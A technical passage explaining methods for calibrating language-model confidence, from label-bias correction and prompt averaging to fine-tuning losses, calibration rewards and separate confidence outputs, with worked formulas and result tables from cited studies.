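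If the developer hasn't released the base model, DACA can use a different one, but BaseCal's projection and Dual-Align need the internal states of a matching pair. The substitute may also be much less accurate than the post-trained model. On the questions where GPT-4o and a small base model agree, the small model may give only moderate probability to answers that GPT-4o almost always gets right, and fitting GPT-4o's confidence to the small model's would then make GPT-4o underconfident. Fitting a temperature with each of two or three unrelated base models is a partial check. If the temperatures differ widely, at least one of the base models is unsuitable. If they are close, the base models could still share the same error, so a labelled sample of 100 or 200 questions is a better test.

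### Removing a preference for certain labels

Some errors come from the answer labels, not from overconfidence in the answer itself. In the earlier planet question, adding 1 to the logit of option A moved Mercury's probability from 0.81 to 0.92 or 0.68, depending on the order of the options. Several methods estimate this kind of preference and divide it out:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i / b_i}{\sum_j p_j / b_j}$$

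Here $b_i$ is the estimated preference for label $i$. The methods differ in how they obtain it.

Contextual calibration replaces the question and options with empty content, such as "N/A", and measures the probability the model gives each label. In the example, the model would give A 0.475 and each other letter 0.175. Dividing by these values returns Mercury to 0.81 in both orders. This takes one extra pass for each prompt format, but it fails if the model's label bias on a meaningless question differs from its bias on a real one.

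Batch calibration sets $b_i$ to the average probability of label $i$ over a batch of real questions, so it needs no extra passes. It assumes that the right answers are spread evenly over the labels, which is reasonable for shuffled exam options but not for many classification tasks. Suppose 5% of messages are spam and a calibrated model gives spam an average probability of 0.05. This average is low because spam is rare, but the method corrects it as if it were a bias. For a message with a spam probability of 0.30, dividing 0.30 by 0.05 and 0.70 by 0.95 and then rescaling raises the spam probability to 0.89.

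PriDe, which comes from the study that separated letter bias from position bias, avoids this assumption by moving the options. For a small share of the questions, it rotates the options until each one has appeared under every letter, then averages the log probabilities of each letter:

$$b_i \propto \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\pi} \ln P(\ell_i \mid x_\pi)\Bigr)$$

The sum runs over the $k$ rotations $\pi$ of the question. Every option contributes equally to every letter's average, so the effect of the content cancels and only the preference for the letter and its position remains. PriDe then applies the average preference to the other questions. Rotating 5% of a set of four-option questions raises the average number of passes per question from 1 to 1.15. The method fails if the preference varies between questions, for example if a model favors A only when it doesn't know the answer.

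None of these methods corrects general overconfidence. Dividing out a preference for label A leaves the other differences between logits as large as before, so a model without label bias that assigns a probability of 0.992 to answers that are right 70% of the time will still do so. It makes sense to remove the label bias first and then fit a temperature.

### Averaging over orders and paraphrases

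Averaging the probabilities over several versions of a question can lower confidence as well as reduce bias. If an answer gets 0.99 in four versions and 0.10 in a fifth, its average is 0.81. Averaging over more versions also takes more computation.

CAPE, a method that averages over different orders of the options, has given inconsistent results. In Luo and colleagues' 2025 tests, it lowered the average ECE on MMLU for all 11 models, including Gemma 3 12B (from 0.237 to 0.139). In their 2026 tests, it raised ECE for two of three models, including Qwen2.5 14B (from 0.167 to 0.180). Averaging can help much only if the answers change with the order, and it isn't designed to produce any particular level of confidence.

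Paraphrases vary the wording instead of the order. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) spread a fixed number of responses across different phrasings of the same question and measured uncertainty by how much the responses differed in meaning. With 12 responses from GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.835 when all came from one phrasing and 0.874 when they came from four. Using six phrasings also raised AUROC for Llama 2 7B Chat, from 0.792 to 0.836, but hardly changed it for the base model (0.875 to 0.881).

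Cox and colleagues call this better calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking, and their uncertainty measure isn't a probability. The result supports spreading a fixed number of samples over several phrasings to pick out doubtful answers. It doesn't show that the share of samples giving an answer will then match how often such answers are correct. Paraphrasing also fails when the model makes the same mistake in every phrasing, or when a paraphrase changes the question.

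### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

A system that uses P(True) usually asks a model to judge an answer it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects the model's confidence by keeping the question and answer the same and changing whether the assistant or the user appeared to have given the answer. The models were more overconfident when the answer appeared as their own. Since the answer was the same in both cases, the extra confidence can't come from evidence that it is right.

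The remedy is to quote the model's answer in a new user message and ask whether it is correct. This takes one more pass through the model and needs no labels or access to the weights. It won't help when the confidence comes from the option letters or the original response, because neither involves judging an earlier answer. It could also make calibration worse in a model that tends to agree with its users, and the result may depend on whether the message is worded as "I think the answer is B" or "Someone suggested B".

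For questions with listed options, one can compare such wordings without labels by asking about each option separately and adding up the confidences. The totals were far above 100% when the options were presented as the models' own answers. A wording that brings the total closer to 100% removes at least some of this excess, although a model that gave each of four options 25% would also total 100%.

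## Training methods that keep the probabilities calibrated

Corrections applied after training leave the model itself overconfident, and they often need refitting when the questions change. A developer who controls training can instead change the fine-tuning targets or the reward, or train a separate output to predict whether an answer is right. Most tests of these methods use open-weight models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

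### Softer targets in fine-tuning

Repeated passes over a small fine-tuning dataset can make a model overconfident. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked this in image classifiers and in Llama 3 8B. Calibration error on held-out questions was lowest early in training, and later passes raised it while improving accuracy only slightly.

Label smoothing, an older remedy, gives the right answer a target of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1 and divides $\varepsilon$ among the other options. With four options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss for an answer that is right with probability $a$ is lowest at a confidence of

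$$0.9a + 0.033(1-a)$$

Label smoothing can train a model to assign a probability of 0.90 to an answer that is always right and 0.64 to one that is right 70% of the time. It therefore pushes the model toward underconfidence, and calibrates it only if this happens to cancel the overconfidence from repeated training.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* tested a version that varies $\varepsilon$ with the model's confidence. On exam questions like those used for training, it lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.178 to 0.050, while accuracy fell by one point. For Mistral 7B, ECE fell from 0.335 to only 0.190, and accuracy fell by six points. Average accuracy on five other benchmarks dropped by about 14 to 16 points for all four models in the study.

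Xie, Tang and colleagues' own method, EUA-Cal, uses the model from early in training as a reference:

1. Fine-tune normally, and save the model at an early point chosen on validation questions.
2. Record its probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$ for each training question.
3. Average its internal features over the training questions that share each answer label. Compute a second set of probabilities, $p^{\text{proto}}$, from how closely a question's features match each average.
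4. Train with the usual log loss plus two penalties for moving away from these probabilities.

For a question with right answer $y$, the loss is

$$-\ln p_y + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{proto}}\,\|\,p)$$

It is lowest when the right answer's probability is

$$\frac{1 + \alpha\,p^{\text{early}}_y + \beta\,p^{\text{proto}}_y}{1+\alpha+\beta}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, this target is 0.997 if both references gave the right answer a probability of 0.99, and 0.886 if both gave it 0.60. EUA-Cal is thus a form of label smoothing that softens the target more on questions where the early model gave the right answer a lower probability.

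The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The last three rows give results on questions from a different dataset than the one used for fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EUA-Cal | ECE, ordinary | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 0.813 | 0.809 | 0.172 | 0.152 | 0.036 |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
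| SciQ | SciQ | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| ARC-Easy | SciQ | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 0.721 | 0.731 | 0.254 | 0.218 | 0.125 |

EUA-Cal cut the calibration error by about half or more in all three shift tests, but an ECE of 0.09 or 0.125 is still too high for a threshold based on costs. Using a late model as the reference raised ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.036 to 0.097. Since the later passes add little accuracy, one could first try keeping the early model, which takes less compute.

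### Calibration as a training objective

Xiao and colleagues, whose account of preference collapse appears earlier, proposed calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). It adds a calibration term to the log loss:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,c\,L_{\text{cal}}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the log loss and $c$ is a fixed scale. The term $L_{\text{cal}}$ sorts answers into bins by confidence and pushes the confidence in each bin towards the bin's accuracy. If the bins contain training answers that the model has memorised, their accuracy is close to 100%, so the term raises confidence when it should lower it.

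*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, four of whose five authors also worked on CFT, compares it with a newer method called CALM. CALM uses bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset for the logit, then solves

$$\max_{\phi}\; H(p_{\phi,\theta}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L_{\text{CE}}(\theta';\phi)$$

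where $\phi$ stands for the multipliers and offsets, $\theta$ for the model's weights, and $H$ for the average entropy on held-out questions. The inner problem keeps the model accurate on the training data. The outer one makes it less certain, and needs no labels. An exact solution would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so CALM approximates the inner solution with 20 training steps on a copy of the model.

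The table shows the ECE on multiple-choice exam questions after training or fitting on similar questions, and after doing so on Alpaca's general instructions.

| Model | Before | Exam: temperature | Exam: CFT | Exam: CALM | Alpaca: temperature | Alpaca: CFT | Alpaca: CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.241 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
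| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

When exam questions were available for training, fitting a single temperature gave a lower ECE than either training method for all four models. CFT raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points in this setting but left ECE near 0.24, much as ordinary fine-tuning might. The scale $c$ was only 0.001, so the calibration term may have been too weak to matter.

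CALM did better than temperature scaling for three of the four models when both were fitted only to Alpaca. But the temperature fitted to Alpaca for Llama was 0.53, which makes the model more confident, while the temperature needed for exam questions was 2.18. As in the tests of ATS, fitting the temperature to general text puts temperature scaling at a disadvantage.

CALM's objective also has a weakness. Raising entropy reduces a model's overconfidence, but nothing in the objective stops the increase once confidence matches accuracy. The researchers chose the learning rates that gave the lowest ECE among settings that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results also varied widely between runs. Over three random seeds, Mistral's ECE had a mean of 0.149 and a standard deviation of 0.121.

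### Why a proper scoring rule changes the incentive

A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right gives a model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to this reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ in its text. Its reward is $y - (q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

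$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[R] &= p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \\ &= p^2 - (q-p)^2\end{aligned}$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best policy is to state the true chance of being right. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.99 gives an average reward of 0.41, while stating 0.70 gives 0.49. The first term grows with $p$, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right.

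Not every proper scoring rule keeps that second incentive. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer certain to be wrong would earn 0 with a stated confidence of 0, so the model would earn more by giving the wrong answer.

#### Do the token probabilities improve too?

RLCR calibrates the confidence that the model states in its text, but its reward doesn't depend on the probability of the answer's tokens. In the earlier example of reward training, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If the model states the correct confidence with either answer, A gets an average reward of 0.49 and B gets 0.09. The gap of 0.40 is the same as with the ordinary reward (0.7 − 0.3). With $\beta = 0.1$, training would therefore still move A's token probability from 0.70 to 0.992, even though the model states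 "70%" next to it.

This calculation assumes an idealised optimum. Real training could also change the token probabilities, because stated and token-based confidence depend on the same weights. But the two can diverge. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation between them generally rose with size in base models but fell in instruction-tuned ones. In the larger instruction-tuned models, token-based confidence often approached 1. The study didn't test RLCR, but its results are a reason to measure both kinds of confidence before relying on the token probabilities of a model trained with it.

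Leng and colleagues also target stated confidence, with two methods for correcting reward models that give higher scores to confident wording. One trains the reward model on responses with confidence scores attached, so that it rewards high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusts the reward during training by comparing each response's score with a running average of past scores. Neither method needs an answer key. Both reduced the calibration error of stated confidence while performing comparably to ordinary reinforcement learning. Here too, it remains unclear whether the token probabilities improve.

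### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Some reward methods use token probabilities. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) generate ten responses to each question and rank them by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer, averaged over the answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 count as confident, and 0.40 and 0.35 as doubtful. The ranking requires no labels and serves as preference data, either for a reward model and PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) or for DPO.

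Rewarding confidence could, counterintuitively, reduce overconfidence if better reasoning leads to more confident answers. The model would then learn to reason better, and its accuracy would rise to match its confidence.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, PPO | ECE, before | ECE, PPO | ECE, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (distilled), GSM8K | 0.537 | 0.586 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
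| Qwen2.5 7B (distilled), MultiArith | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 0.856 | 0.881 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC-Easy | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 0.545 | 0.611 | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |

The DPO version raised ECE in five of the six cases. The PPO version lowered ECE most for Gemma on ARC-Easy, but Gemma was wrong on only 3% of those questions, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.03 of its original ECE of 0.161. Gemma must have been mostly underconfident, so rewarding confidence helped. For Phi-2, ECE fell by 5.5 points while accuracy rose by 6.7, so the improvement came from higher accuracy and confidence didn't fall. van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce confident factual errors. The method is better suited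 to improving reasoning without labels than to correcting an overconfident model.

### Training the decision token directly

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues study tasks that end in one choice, such as an option letter or "Safe" against "Unsafe", and apply a loss to the token that states the choice. They first checked whether an ordinary reward could favour responses that happen to have moderate confidence. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. Between 95% and almost 100% of the responses gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, so there were very few moderate-confidence responses for a reward to favour.

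The cause was the copying effect described earlier. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice, the model switched to that choice in 92% to 100% of cases and was still almost certain of its answer.

Their method trains the reasoning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same question, but takes the decision token out of that objective. Instead, this token gets a log loss with a target that depends on the result:

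- If the decision is right, the target is a probability of 1 for that option.
- If it is wrong, the target is the same probability for every option.

They chose equal probabilities because a stronger penalty could make the final choice contradict the reasoning. With equal probabilities, however, the loss isn't a proper scoring rule. For example, if a fixed set of responses all choose the same one of two options and 70% of them are right, the loss is lowest when the model gives that option a probability of 0.70 + 0.30/2 = 0.85 instead of 0.70.

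The training set was either 500 questions from CommonsenseQA or 500 texts from OpenAI's content moderation set. The test sets for distribution shift were OpenBookQA and XSTest, a set of prompts that test safety judgements. The table shows accuracy before the slash and ECE after it, averaged over Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (shifted) | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest (shifted) |
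|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 0.750 / 0.226 | 0.863 / 0.123 | 0.794 / 0.193 | 0.798 / 0.189 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.763 / 0.074 | 0.869 / 0.046 | 0.865 / 0.042 | 0.830 / 0.090 |
| GRPO | 0.798 / 0.187 | 0.911 / 0.077 | 0.885 / 0.113 | 0.846 / 0.153 |
| GRPO with the decision-token loss | 0.784 / 0.131 | 0.925 / 0.030 | 0.889 / 0.076 | 0.854 / 0.103 |

The decision-token loss lowered GRPO's ECE on all four sets and kept most of GRPO's accuracy. It also improved ranking. For the smallest model, AUROC on the moderation set rose from 0.57 with ordinary GRPO to 0.78 with the decision-token loss.

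Supervised fine-tuning had the lowest ECE on three of the four sets, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the fine-tuned models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. Reasoning both raises accuracy and saturates the decision token's probability. Yaldiz and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint of each trained model on the test set, so the results for all the trained models may be somewhat too favorable.

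The weight of the new loss has to be chosen carefully. For the smallest model, raising the weight fivefold lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.160 to 0.043 but raised it on OpenBookQA from 0.053 to 0.096. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary GRPO lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA only from 0.244 to 0.231, because the penalty held the model close to a starting point that was already overconfident. EUA-Cal's similar penalty works because its reference is better calibrated.

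### A separate confidence output

A developer can also leave the answer probabilities alone and train another output to predict whether the model is right. *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models to do this, using answers graded as right or wrong. The new output is used as the confidence instead of the token probabilities, so it can be calibrated even if they are saturated. Its value depends on whether the model learns to recognise its errors or learns a shortcut that works only on familiar questions.

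Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, added LoRA weights and a small linear output to ten open-weight models. They trained these models to predict, before answering, how much probability the original model would give to the right option. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA and a set of arithmetic problems, and the test questions covered topics that were not in the training questions.

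Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the new output had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Part of this increase could come from replacing a written number with a trained output, but the increase was large for every model and dataset.

They then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, defined from the entropy over its $M$ options:

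$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether that option is right or wrong. A prediction that follows consistency therefore can't reveal the model's confident errors.

| Qwen3.5 9B, trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
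| MedMCQA, different medical topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, different kinds of calculation | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the trained output gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong answer. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing. On arithmetic, where the categories are much more alike than the medical topics, the output followed real accuracy almost perfectly. Yax and colleagues found the same contrast across the ten models, whose predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

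This means a separate output adds little beyond a rescaled token probability in domains far from its training data, because consistency can be computed from the option probabilities without any training. The weights in this experiment also left the model unable to answer questions, so a system would have to switch them on for an extra pass and off for the answer.

### Retraining or correcting afterwards

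The choice between changing the training and correcting the probabilities afterwards often depends on access, because changing a loss or reward requires control of the training, while fitting a temperature requires only the option probabilities. Post-hoc correction is also faster. For a 7 or 8 billion parameter model on one A100 processor, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* reports times of less than a minute for a temperature, about 10 minutes for label smoothing and about two hours for CALM. CALM also needs about 38 GB of memory, compared with 15 GB for a temperature. None of the three methods slows the model down afterwards.

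Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's accuracy, but retraining can. GRPO raises it, while CALM lowered it for Mistral. A developer who retrains a model only to improve calibration therefore has to retest it on its other tasks.

Post-hoc correction is also hard to beat on ECE when labels from the right domain are available. Yaldiz and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression on part of the moderation set and applied it to both kinds of GRPO model. The table gives the average ECE over the three sizes.

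| Model | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest (shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.113 | 0.153 |
| GRPO, then isotonic regression | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| GRPO with the decision-token loss | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| GRPO with the decision-token loss, then isotonic regression | 0.033 | 0.049 |

Applying isotonic regression to the ordinary GRPO models worked better than using the decision-token loss alone, even on the shifted set. Combining the two gave the lowest average error on each set, although for the 8B model on XSTest, isotonic regression gave a lower error after ordinary GRPO (0.016) than after training with the decision-token loss (0.035).

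Retraining makes most sense for a developer who is about to fine-tune the model anyway, because stopping earlier or adding a term to the loss then takes little extra work. It is also worth considering when confidence ranks answers badly, because rescaling can't fix the ranking. A post-hoc correction is the better first step for an existing model when a few hundred labels from the target domain are available. If the model will be used in domains without labels, EUA-Cal's results suggest that training can reduce the calibration error under domain shift, but the remaining error still has to be measured on each new domain.
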